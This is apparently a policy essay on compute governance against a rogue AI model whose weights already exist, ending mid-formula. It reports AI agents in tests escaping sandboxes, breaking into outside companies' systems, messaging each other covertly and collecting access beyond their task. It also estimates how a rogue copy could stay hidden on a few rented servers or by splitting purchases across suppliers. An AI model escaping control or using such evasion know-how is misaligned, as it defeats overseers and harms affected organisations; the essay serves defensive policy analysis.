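# Controls on Training Compute and Controls on Inference Compute Against a Rogue AI Model That Already Exists

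## Training, inference and the model that already exists

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power, or compute, that AI models need. Most of that compute comes from specialized chips in large data centers, so a government that can count or withhold those chips has some control over what companies do with them. Most rules and proposals in the field apply to training, the long computation that produces a model. A finished model needs much less compute to run, and a rule about training does not by itself take away the machines the model runs on.

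The gap matters most for a rogue model, meaning a trained model that pursues goals its developer did not intend and operates outside anyone's effective control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the definition of loss of control in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which is that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Whether it is costly or impossible depends a good deal on where the model is running and who owns the machines.

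### How a model uses compute

Training produces a file of weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. During training, chips pass enormous amounts of data through the model and adjust the weights a little at a time, so that its output comes closer to what the data contain. Engineers measure this work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with fractional parts. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists the factors that determine the total: the model's design and size, the amount of data, the number of passes over it and the training algorithm. Using the model after training ends does not add to this total.

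Developers then usually continue with post-training. They fine-tune the model on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success. It is no longer safe to assume that post-training takes much less compute than the main run, which Sastry and colleagues described as typical in 2024. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it checked its safeguards on smaller ones, so post-training now includes runs big enough for a company to schedule and pause as major projects. But changes that take very little compute can also alter a model's behavior a great deal, as Sastry and colleagues point out, and can make it less safe.

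Inference means running the finished model, either to answer a question or to take a series of actions on a computer. Each running stream of work counts here as one copy, and the same hardware usually serves many copies at once. The compute needed for inference is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the number of copies. Inference has no natural endpoint, so it is more useful to measure its compute as a rate (how much hardware, for how long), whereas training compute is measured as a total.

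Sastry and colleagues collected estimates suggesting that inference already took up most AI compute by 2024, because so many people were using AI products. They guessed that running one copy of a model took very little of it, perhaps a few dozen chips at the time. Regulators can find and measure inference as a whole because it happens on an industrial scale, but they could miss a single copy running among all the others.

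### Why regulators reach for compute

Building a model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because very few suppliers produce it. They were mainly considering large-scale development, and not all four properties hold for a model that only needs to run.

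Detectability suffers most when the rogue model already exists. A cluster for large training runs holds tens of thousands of chips and draws tens of megawatts. One 20,000-chip cluster that Amazon's cloud business announced would have drawn more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking and cooling. Buildings that need this much power also need permits and grid connections, and satellites can usually see them. A single copy of a rogue model doesn't need a building of its own, and satellite images of a data center don't show which models are running inside. The owner has to check and tell someone.

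Excludability holds up better, because whoever physically possesses a chip can keep others off it, if necessary by disconnecting the network cable or the power. Hackers can use someone else's chips without permission, but the owner can remove them after noticing them. Weights are different, since copying them costs almost nothing and deleting the original leaves the copies intact. The excludability of chips is the main reason to think that controls on inference could work at all, because owners can keep a model off their machines if they know about it.

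Chips are also easy to quantify. An inspector can count them and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth, which allows a regulator to set a threshold. These figures show how large a machine is, but not what it is computing.

One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data center GPUs, the usual kind of AI chip, when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Because the supply chain depends on so few companies, a government can restrict it, but this would affect only chips that haven't been sold yet, and a rogue model can use the ones already in place.

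Sastry and colleagues rate the trained model itself on the same scale, scoring it low on detectability and quantifiability and only medium on excludability. They base their case for regulating development on these ratings. They argue that rules on deployment cannot be enough because individual copies run on relatively little compute, which makes it extremely hard to tell which computers are running them, and because weights spread through sharing and theft. This is a strong reason to act before training ends, but mostly a warning for an official who has to deal with a model that is already trained. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute governance can still identify the actors with the largest inference capacity. But they also recommend exempting small-scale compute from any controls, partly to protect privacy, and this would exempt the machines on which a small number of copies could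 run.

### The power to restrict training, post-training and inference

According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a government that wants to halt dangerous AI activity may need separate powers to restrict training, post-training and inference. It might, for instance, restrict training by capping compute, and restrict inference to stop misuse or to stop AI systems from carrying out AI research with nobody in control. If dangerous systems already exist, the paper says, governance would have to focus on inference, and measures specific to training would be less relevant.

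Controls on training and post-training are less relevant to a model that already exists because they can't stop it from running unchanged, but they still have some use. A rogue model, or people working with it, might try to train a successor, and a cap on training would hinder that. Controls on post-training matter sooner, since anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them to remove the safety training.

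Barnett and colleagues sketch a plan for if world leaders act only after substantial harm. Governments would first deal with the emergency and then set up global monitoring of compute. They would use the monitoring mainly to limit training, but it might also have to cover post-training and inference of existing models. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer computers, unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread or dangerous work comes to need very little compute. They also warn that regulating dangerous AI after its release will require much more invasive measures and may be impossible. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favor preparing for an early halt, so the warning helps their case. But Sastry and colleagues had already reached much the same view of how hard deployment is to police. Several of them worked at OpenAI, and their paper endorses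 no particular policy.

### Where the weights are

An official who wants to stop a rogue model needs someone to order to do it, and who that is depends on where the weights are. The three possibilities below call for quite different controls. Two come from Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, an essay that defines a rogue deployment as one in which the developer's safety measures are absent, and separates deployments inside the developer's data center from those on hardware elsewhere. The third is the public release of the weights.

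A model that still runs inside its developer's data centers might have started an unmonitored copy of itself on computers it was already allowed to use for research. Redwood Research thinks this could be harder to prevent than theft of the weights, because a limit on how much data may leave the building should catch a very large file. It is also easier to end, because everyone knows where the data center is and someone can shut the whole site down, although that would be disruptive. The authorities have to deal with only one company, which has staff on site, logs and legal obligations, and which can stop the runs, cancel the credentials and lock up the weights. OpenAI did much of this on its own initiative in July 2026, after models under test had entered another company's systems. It deactivated and encrypted the research model involved and closed it to its researchers, as OpenAI (2026)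 reported in an update to its first disclosure.

If someone, or the model itself, copies the weights to machines the developer does not control, the developer can no longer shut those copies down. Each hardware owner can still remove whatever is on its machines, whether that owner is a large cloud company, a small firm that rents out GPUs, or a business that does not know its servers are hosting anything. The authorities have to work out which owner to contact, and do so again each time the model moves. They can follow payments, customer records, network traffic and unusual power use. At the start there may be only a handful of copies, so finding all of them is at least a sensible goal. Gruetzemacher adds that a contained system may have left dormant copies on scattered devices, ready to start again when the emergency measures end. A dormant copy is a stored file that uses no AI chips, so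 controls on compute will not detect it until it runs.

If the weights are public, the authorities have no list of who holds them, and taking the file off a website does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. Lawful users will also be running the same model for ordinary work, so an inspector who finds it on a server learns very little. The authorities would have to either ban the model for everyone or judge each deployment by what it does. They can still ask the owners of large amounts of hardware who is using the hardware and for what, which may limit the size of a rogue deployment but will not prevent a small one.

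A model can move from its developer's data center to outside machines, and from there into public circulation, but it does not move back. Acting quickly is valuable in large part because there are many more ways to intervene while the model is still only in the developer's data center.

### The test incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that while it was testing the hacking ability of several of its models, they had escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They had also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to exchange messages and divide up the work, and some strayed from their assigned problem to collect access that might be useful to the group.

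The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth in September. In all four, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident in its own testing. In that case, the testers had connected the model to the internet on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta has also said that its models entered real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

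No model in these incidents sustained itself outside its developer's control. Anthropic stated in July that Claude had not copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape in any of the three cases. The July account leaned towards operational failure as the explanation, but the September assessment was harsher about the models' conduct, citing reckless behavior and a tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real. Anthropic still found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. OpenAI's incident involved more coordination, but the model that drove it was an internal research model being tested, so its inference stayed on hardware that OpenAI could switch off. Sourbut (2026) writes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that intrusions into other people's systems and breakouts from test environments have now happened,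 while full escape remains hypothetical.

All of these incidents therefore occurred in the most favorable position, and even there the record is not very reassuring. Some of OpenAI's staff noticed unauthorized messages and internet access in late May, but the company connected its models to the Hugging Face intrusion only on July 20. Anthropic's fourth incident dated from January and came to light in August. In each case the developer could have shut the model off at any time, but for weeks or months nobody knew there was a reason to.

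METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) looks at the same position more broadly. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to internal models and non-public information at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments at that time, but that these would not have held out well against security measures. It expected their robustness to increase substantially within months. The companies took part voluntarily, and any of them could have withdrawn without public notice. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Platformer, put the Hugging Face incident at "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by a route that runs through the AI company itself. That figure is a personal judgment, and there is no scale to check it against. More specifically, Cotra worries that one more jump in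 cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try hard to keep a hidden deployment going inside a company.

So far, evidence about whether models can survive on outside machines comes from laboratory experiments. In October 2026 Anthropic published experiments in which GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and stronger models replicated themselves from start to finish, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic also suggested small models may be months away from replicating themselves on household devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. The experimenters had simplified the tests and removed some of the security steps, so the results are better evidence that models can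 carry out the whole sequence than that they could do so against defended machines.

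## What training-run rules leave uncovered once the weights exist

If a model established itself on outside machines, today's compute laws would still impose a number of duties on the company that trained it, but almost none on the owner of the machines. Legislators wanted to find the few models that might turn out to be dangerous and make their developers examine them, so it makes sense that the laws regulate developers. Determining whether they would also constrain a rogue model requires going through them duty by duty.

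### Four questions for any compute rule

An official can audit a statute, a draft bill or a voluntary code with the same four questions:

1. What triggers the rule? Usually it is a quantity (training FLOP, chips owned, revenue) combined with an event, such as starting a training run or releasing a model.
2. Who owes the duty? It could be the company that trained the model, the company that offers it to customers, the owner of the hardware or the person using it.
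3. What does that party have to do? Filing a report is a very different duty from guarding the weights or switching something off.
4. Does any of this still bind when the model is trained and its developer has lost control of it?

The last question takes the most work. The official imagines a copy of the weights on a rented server that the developer cannot reach and whose owner does not know what it is hosting. For each duty, the official checks whether anyone could still perform it, and whether performing it would help someone find the copy, stop it or understand it. Some duties still apply in law but fail this test. In California, for example, a developer whose weights have leaked must still review its published safety framework every year, but the review does not help anyone do any of those things.

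### Four laws put to the test

The EU AI Act, which is in force, defines a class of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" in Article 51 and presumes that a model belongs to it if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (Prighter, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models*). A provider can contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The changes include later deadlines for high-risk systems and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS describes the Act's basic approach as unchanged (*Sprejet digitalni omnibus za umetno inteligenco*).

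In the United States, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on taking office, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in amended form in March 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both state laws are under some threat because a December 2025 federal order directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

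The table's duties for the EU Act and the executive order follow the summary in Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). The duties for the states follow the statutes, which appear in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, and in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| Law and status in December 2026 | Trigger | Who owes the duty | Main duties | What still helps after loss of control |
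|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: in force | Over 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute, or designation by the Commission | The provider that places the model on the EU market | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Evaluation records and incident reports |
| US Executive Order 14110: revoked | Over 10^26 operations; separately, possession of a large computing cluster | The developer; the cluster's owner | Report training plans, weight security and test results; report the cluster | Nothing now. Cluster reports would have shown who held large amounts of hardware |
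| California SB 53: in force | Over 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Whoever trained the model or began to; several duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, secure unreleased weights, report incidents | Incident report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act: takes effect January 1, 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement filed with a state office | Incident report within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger; named contacts at large developers |

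Most of what remains in the last column is incident reporting, so the coverage depends on what counts as an incident. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. But the list of critical safety incidents, which developers must report, is narrower. Exfiltration of the weights and loss of control count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts. The only category that requires no harm is a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, and the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk.

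If a model copied itself to a rented server and had not yet hurt anyone, California law might not require its developer to report it, depending on how the model got out. New York's law uses the same definitions. Anyone revising these laws with a rogue model in mind should probably start by making confirmed exfiltration reportable whether or not injuries follow.

California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, while New York's 72 hours can start earlier, when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. OpenAI had warning signs for weeks before it linked the Hugging Face intrusion to its models, so New York's earlier start could make a real difference in a similar case, if that case qualified as an incident.

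In the EU, the status of unreleased models is unclear. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) narrows this exclusion somewhat by saying that a provider that builds a systemic-risk model into a system and puts it into service cannot claim an exemption for internal use. The exclusion still seems to cover models under test, which included the research model behind OpenAI's July incident. The state laws are clearer. They require large developers to send the state regular summaries, every three months by default, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models.

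### The gaps

The oldest models face the lightest requirements. The EU has separate transitional rules for models on the market before August 2, 2025. California's definition of a frontier model has no start date, so it covers earlier models with enough training compute, but their developers must publish a transparency report only when they release a new or substantially modified model. California's security duty applies to unreleased weights, so if an old model's weights are already public, little beyond incident reporting still applies.

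Many capable models are also below the threshold. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 3.5×10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a third of the EU threshold, yet it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. California's legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that this may call for more legislation. For now the state encourages developers to report incidents with such models but does not require it. The EU is better equipped because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. But someone has to know the model is dangerous first, and the resulting duties still fall on its provider.

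Developers can also stay under a threshold while gaining capability that would normally put them over it. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, identify four ways:

- Fine-tuning: further training of a model that sits below the threshold.
- Reuse: training a new model with the help of an existing one, most familiarly by distillation, in which the new model learns from the older one's output. They estimate that this can cut the compute needed about tenfold.
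- Expansion: adding untrained parameters to a trained model instead of starting again, with savings of 20% to 76% in the experiments they collected.
- Inference: leaving the weights alone and spending more compute on each request. By their estimate, 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can usually replace about 100 times as much training compute, and in mathematics and coding the trade can go further.

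Legislators have dealt with some of this. The EU counts all compute used to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, and Pistillo and Villalobos think expansion would probably count too. California and New York count compute from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Distillation remains difficult because the student is a separate model with its own, smaller total, although the law firm Fenwick points out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that EU regulators could still classify the student by its capabilities. None of these laws counts inference, and Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the EU Act, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging code of practice attach no obligations to it.

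Counting post-training compute toward a threshold does little to control a rogue model. Pistillo and Villalobos found a statistically significant gain in general performance, of about 2%, only when fine-tuning reached 14.4% of the original training compute, and they suggest counting fine-tuning compute when it exceeds 15%. But a model that can already sustain itself needs no general improvement. Someone who wanted to remove its safety training or sharpen one skill would never need enough compute to come near a threshold. According to Heim and Koessler, fine-tuning usually took about 1% of pre-training compute in 2024. Small changes still take little compute, even though leading developers' reinforcement-learning runs have grown.

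Extra inference is a more serious gap, because it makes a model more capable after its weights have gone through whatever checks applied to them. Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), thinks it threatens the whole threshold approach. Pistillo and Villalobos worry less about commercial developers, since a product that costs far more per request is harder to sell at scale. But a rogue model has no customers and might be running on hardware someone else pays for. It is still constrained, because more inference takes more machines, or more time on the same ones, and a larger operation is easier to notice.

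The last and most important gap is that the operator of a rogue model is usually not its developer. Ansari treats the developer, the company that deploys a model, the end user and anyone who fine-tunes it as separate roles. Training laws mostly deal with the developer. Under SB 53, a frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model or started to. That definition might arguably cover someone who fine-tunes another company's frontier model, but it does not cover someone who steals the weights and runs them, or the firm that rents out the GPUs. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that not every modification creates a new model, so a person can change a model somewhat without taking on a provider's duties.

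New York's RAISE Act comes closest to covering the place where a model runs. It applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so a rogue copy on a server in Manhattan would be in scope. One of its enforcement clauses refers to "any person" who operates a large frontier model without a current disclosure statement. But only large frontier developers have to file that statement, and the clause would be hard to apply to a hosting company that had never heard of the model.

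California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by requiring developers to build in a full shutdown capability before they began training, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes. The law firm ZwillGen lists this among the requirements that SB 53 left out. The shutdown capability would have helped with a model in its developer's own data center, but much less with a copy running somewhere the developer could not reach. SB 1047 also included identity checks on data center customers, but only when a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, a limit that Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* quotes from the bill. Because that threshold was based on training, a customer renting a few servers to run a finished model would have fallen below it.

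### What the rules still contribute

These laws would help officials dealing with a rogue model, first by giving them a partial list of the models it might be. EU providers have to notify the Commission of models over the threshold, and large developers in New York will have to name three contacts for government inquiries. The list will get long. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 by the end of 2028, with 81 above 10^26. The list also provides names but little that would help anyone recognize the model. California's transparency reports cover details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, which would not help a data center operator identify the weights on its own machines.

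Evaluations should give responders some idea of what the model can do, and so how quickly they need to act, but responders should treat the results as a minimum. Caparelli Piochi points out that a test at a fixed inference budget cannot describe a model that someone later runs with a larger budget, and proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget they allow and test at that level. This reform is sensible for products, but a rogue model would not be bound by the declared limit.

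Security duties help mainly by making it harder for the weights to get out in the first place. After that, they are still somewhat useful if the developer holds other dangerous models, or if the authorities want to stop anyone from stealing the same weights again.

Both states give members of the public a way to report a critical safety incident, so a GPU rental company that found something alarming on its servers would know where to report it, but would have no obligation to do so. Even for developers, the penalties are modest. In New York, a large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a large developer by definition has more than $500 million in annual revenue.

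The laws also somewhat hinder the training of a large successor, though the obstacle is mostly practical. None of the four prohibits a training run because of its size, and a rogue model or its human helpers probably wouldn't file the required paperwork. But Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million at 2024 rental prices, which they considered optimistic, and whoever supplied that many chips would be well placed to notice. The revoked executive order would have required notice of plans for such a run. A formal cap or halt on training would be a stronger barrier, but a smaller successor, distilled from the first model's output, could still fall below a cap set at these levels.

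### The argument over thresholds

Heim and Koessler make the best-known case for keeping compute thresholds. More training compute correlates with lower error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. These correlations are imperfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They still find it useful because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets, and a threshold spares small companies because large runs are expensive. They also think it is hard to game, because using less compute with the same methods normally produces a weaker model. They would use a threshold only to pick out the models that deserve scrutiny, and would decide on most safeguards after testing those models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that without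 some filter, regulators would have to require costly tests of thousands of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to work. Small models keep overtaking much larger ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters, though this supports the point only indirectly, because parameter count is only part of training compute. Better data and gains at inference also raise capability without adding to the training total. Hooker notes that no government had justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Hooker instead proposes a threshold that moves automatically to a percentile of the models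 released each year, combined with an index of several risk measures. Hooker headed Cohere For AI, and the AI company Cohere turned the argument into a policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024).

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of thresholds, and that regulators can adjust them because the relationship between compute and risk will probably shift gradually. There is some support for both sides. DeepSeek-R1 is the kind of model Hooker warned about, but the laws now in force mostly use thresholds to require reports and evaluations, as Heim and Koessler recommend, and the EU can examine models below its threshold when it has reason to.

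Neither argument changes much for a rogue model that already exists. The advantages Heim and Koessler list apply to training runs. Estimating compute in advance is no help once the run is over, and a cloud provider that can verify a huge training job may see nothing unusual in a few servers doing inference. Exempting small users also exempts some of the machines a rogue copy could run on. Heim and Koessler could fairly answer that they never offered thresholds for this purpose, since they say most AI rules should not depend on training compute.

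Hooker's objection identifies a real danger, since a rogue model from below the threshold might be one that no regulator had registered and nobody had evaluated for dangerous abilities. But the difficulty of predicting capability from compute matters less once the model exists, because investigators who can get a copy of the weights can test it directly instead of using compute as a proxy. A percentile threshold that moves with each year's releases could make things worse. As newer models improve, a model might fall below the threshold even though one with the same abilities was above it two years earlier, and it would be just as able to break into a poorly defended server.

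*Transformer*'s defense deliberately leaves open whether thresholds should rise over time, to follow the frontier, or fall, as smaller models gain dangerous capabilities. Containment is a reason to lower them, because a model that can do harm and keep itself running is a threat however far behind the frontier it is. Yet a fixed threshold already covers more models each year, and a falling one would soon cover a large part of the industry. A list of specific models that evaluators have found dangerous would probably be more useful to data center owners than any FLOP threshold, provided that another rule required the owners to look for those models.

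## Estimating how much inference capacity a rogue model needs

Rules about data centers or rented GPUs usually exempt small users, so a regulator has to decide where to set the threshold. That depends on how much hardware a rogue model would use, which could be a couple of servers or several thousand chips. The amount varies with how many copies are running and how much computation each task takes. A hypothetical model of realistic size makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

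### An illustrative model

The model has 1 trillion parameters, or weights. It uses 100 billion of these, called its active parameters, for each token (a word or piece of a word) it reads or writes. Public models already come close to this. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, has 1 trillion parameters with 32 billion active, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Amazon's Ergo, one of the models compared in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), has 1.1 trillion with 55 billion active.

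1. Storage: at 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, the weights fill 1 TB. A server with eight 80 GB chips has 640 GB of chip memory, so the model needs two servers, with 280 GB to spare.
2. Training: this takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token of training data. With 15 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold of 10^25.
3. Inference: the model no longer has to adjust its weights, so a token takes only about 2 FLOP per active parameter, or 2 × 10^11.
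4. The training cluster: if training took 90 days, the cluster delivered about 1.2 × 10^18 useful FLOP per second. That would take roughly 2,900 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed.
5. The fleet: a copy that writes 50 tokens a second uses 10^13 FLOP per second. The training cluster could therefore run about 116,000 copies, or roughly 100,000.

The number of active parameters cancels out of the last step, so the number of copies in the fleet is three times the number of training tokens, divided by the length of the training run in seconds and by the speed of each copy in tokens per second. A larger model trained on the same data in the same time needs a larger cluster, and that cluster can run as many copies of it as the smaller cluster can run of the smaller model.

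### Why the real fleet would be smaller

The calculation assumes that chips are as busy during inference as during training, but they usually aren't. To write each token, a chip has to fetch the weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Operators reduce this delay by running many copies at once, so that the copies share each fetch of the weights. But each copy also needs its own cache, a stored record of the text it is working on, which takes up memory and must also be fetched.

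Epoch AI calculates that Kimi K2.6, which compresses its cache, needs about 280 MB of cache for 8,000 tokens of text. At that rate, an agent working with 128,000 tokens, such as in a long coding session, needs about 4.5 GB. The 280 GB left on our pair of servers would hold about 60 such agents. The cluster contains about 180 pairs, so it would hold about 11,000 copies instead of 100,000. A competent operator could fit more by spreading one set of weights over more machines. Eight servers sharing one set could hold about 900 of these agents, while four separate pairs could hold about 250.

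Epoch AI fitted its estimates to 111 test runs and found that the chips achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak memory speed. On short requests, a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips would produce about 400,000 tokens a second from Kimi K2.6, enough for 8,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each. The estimated capacity of all the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 drops from 20 billion tokens a second on short requests to 500 million when the model reads 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes. This fortyfold drop probably overstates the loss for a real agent, because Epoch AI treats every request as new, whereas an agent can keep its cache from one step to the next.

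Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes that inference uses 5% to 30% of a chip's peak speed. If our cluster reached 40% of peak in training, this would reduce the number of copies to between 14,000 and 87,000, though using 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster, could raise those numbers by up to a factor of two. I would be suspicious of any single figure, but 10,000 to 100,000 copies is a reasonable range for planning.

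### What a limit would have to cover

A cap on the next training run would not shrink this fleet, because the weights exist and the chips are already in place. It could even free up chips for the fleet, since a cluster barred from training can still run inference. A limit on the total number of chips would shrink the fleet roughly in proportion, so with half the chips, the model could run about half as many copies.

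A limit on the world's total inference capacity would have to be extremely tight to constrain a rogue model. A fleet of 100,000 copies writes 5 million tokens a second, which is 1% of even the lower estimate for the Blackwell chips. That is about 430 billion tokens a day. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, though that count probably includes text the models read. Lawful users would run short long before total capacity fell to 1%. A limit on how many chips any one unidentified user can get is much more promising, and it depends on who owns the chips.

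Regulators also have to choose the right unit for limiting inference capacity. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times. The first figure also accounts for memory and the links between chips. A limit based on arithmetic speed alone, such as one using the US export-control measure TPP, would therefore let inference capacity grow faster than the regulator intended.

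### A few copies, thousands, or a laboratory

Two servers can run dozens of copies of the illustrative model, although with 60 agents each would probably run well below 50 tokens a second. The servers' 16 chips cost about $400 a day at the optimistic 2024 rental prices behind Heim and Koessler's cost estimate. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 500 GB and fit on one server. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes software that runs an even larger model, very slowly, on a machine with 25 GB of memory. No inference control could plausibly deny a rogue model two servers. A threshold low enough to catch 16 chips would also catch a great many small businesses and university departments, and the model could still use machines whose owners hadn't noticed it.

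A thousand copies with long contexts, running four to a chip, would take about 250 chips and cost around $6,000 a day. An inference control has a reasonable chance of working at this scale, because someone has to supply and pay for those chips month after month, and a supplier that checks its customers could ask what the chips are for. But the operator can split the purchase into 16 orders of two servers each, and Ord points out that inference spreads across sites much more easily than training does. A control applied to each supplier separately would miss this.

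The hardware for a workforce that rivals a large laboratory is harder to estimate, because it depends on how much work a token represents. Epoch AI puts the combined staff of all the frontier AI companies at about 10,000 people, and *Counting AGIs* attributes recent progress to thousands to tens of thousands of researchers. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute, a working day comes to about 240,000 tokens. A copy running around the clock at 50 tokens a second writes 4.3 million tokens a day, so 560 copies would match 10,000 people. Epoch AI's other method starts from the tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks that METR had timed with human programmers. It gives 800,000 to 8 million tokens per working day, so matching 10,000 people would take 1,900 to 18,500 copies. At four copies per chip, the two methods give a range of 140 to 4,600 chips.

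Other methods give very different results. A common estimate of the human brain's speed is 10^15 FLOP per second, and dividing the training cluster's speed by that figure gives only about 1,200 workers for the entire cluster. Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI is 7 million workers on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, which scales down to about 42,000 workers on the training cluster.

A rogue model could also match a laboratory's output of tokens much more easily than its work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own office, and reports that none met the standard it expects of an employee. AI research also needs chips for experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* describes a hypothetical leading company that, at the end of 2027, runs a million copies of a model on 6% of its compute and uses around 35% for experiments.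 If that ratio is even roughly right, a rogue model trying to do a laboratory's research would need several times as many chips as its copies alone need. This is the scale of compute that inference controls could most plausibly deny it, provided that suppliers can recognize when many accounts belong to one customer.

### When each task needs more inference

All these figures assume that a copy can work at 50 tokens a second without unusually long reasoning. Toby Ord, of Oxford University's AI governance initiative, argues that the most capable models may need far more inference per task, which would make chips matter more and weights matter less.

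*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, from February 2025, starts from reports that AI companies were getting only modest gains from larger pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict text. Meanwhile OpenAI's o1 had improved by reasoning for longer before it answered. Earlier research suggested that ten times as much inference often helps as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. Ord turns this into a rule of thumb, counting in factors of ten:

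effective scale = pre-training scale + 0.7 × extra inference

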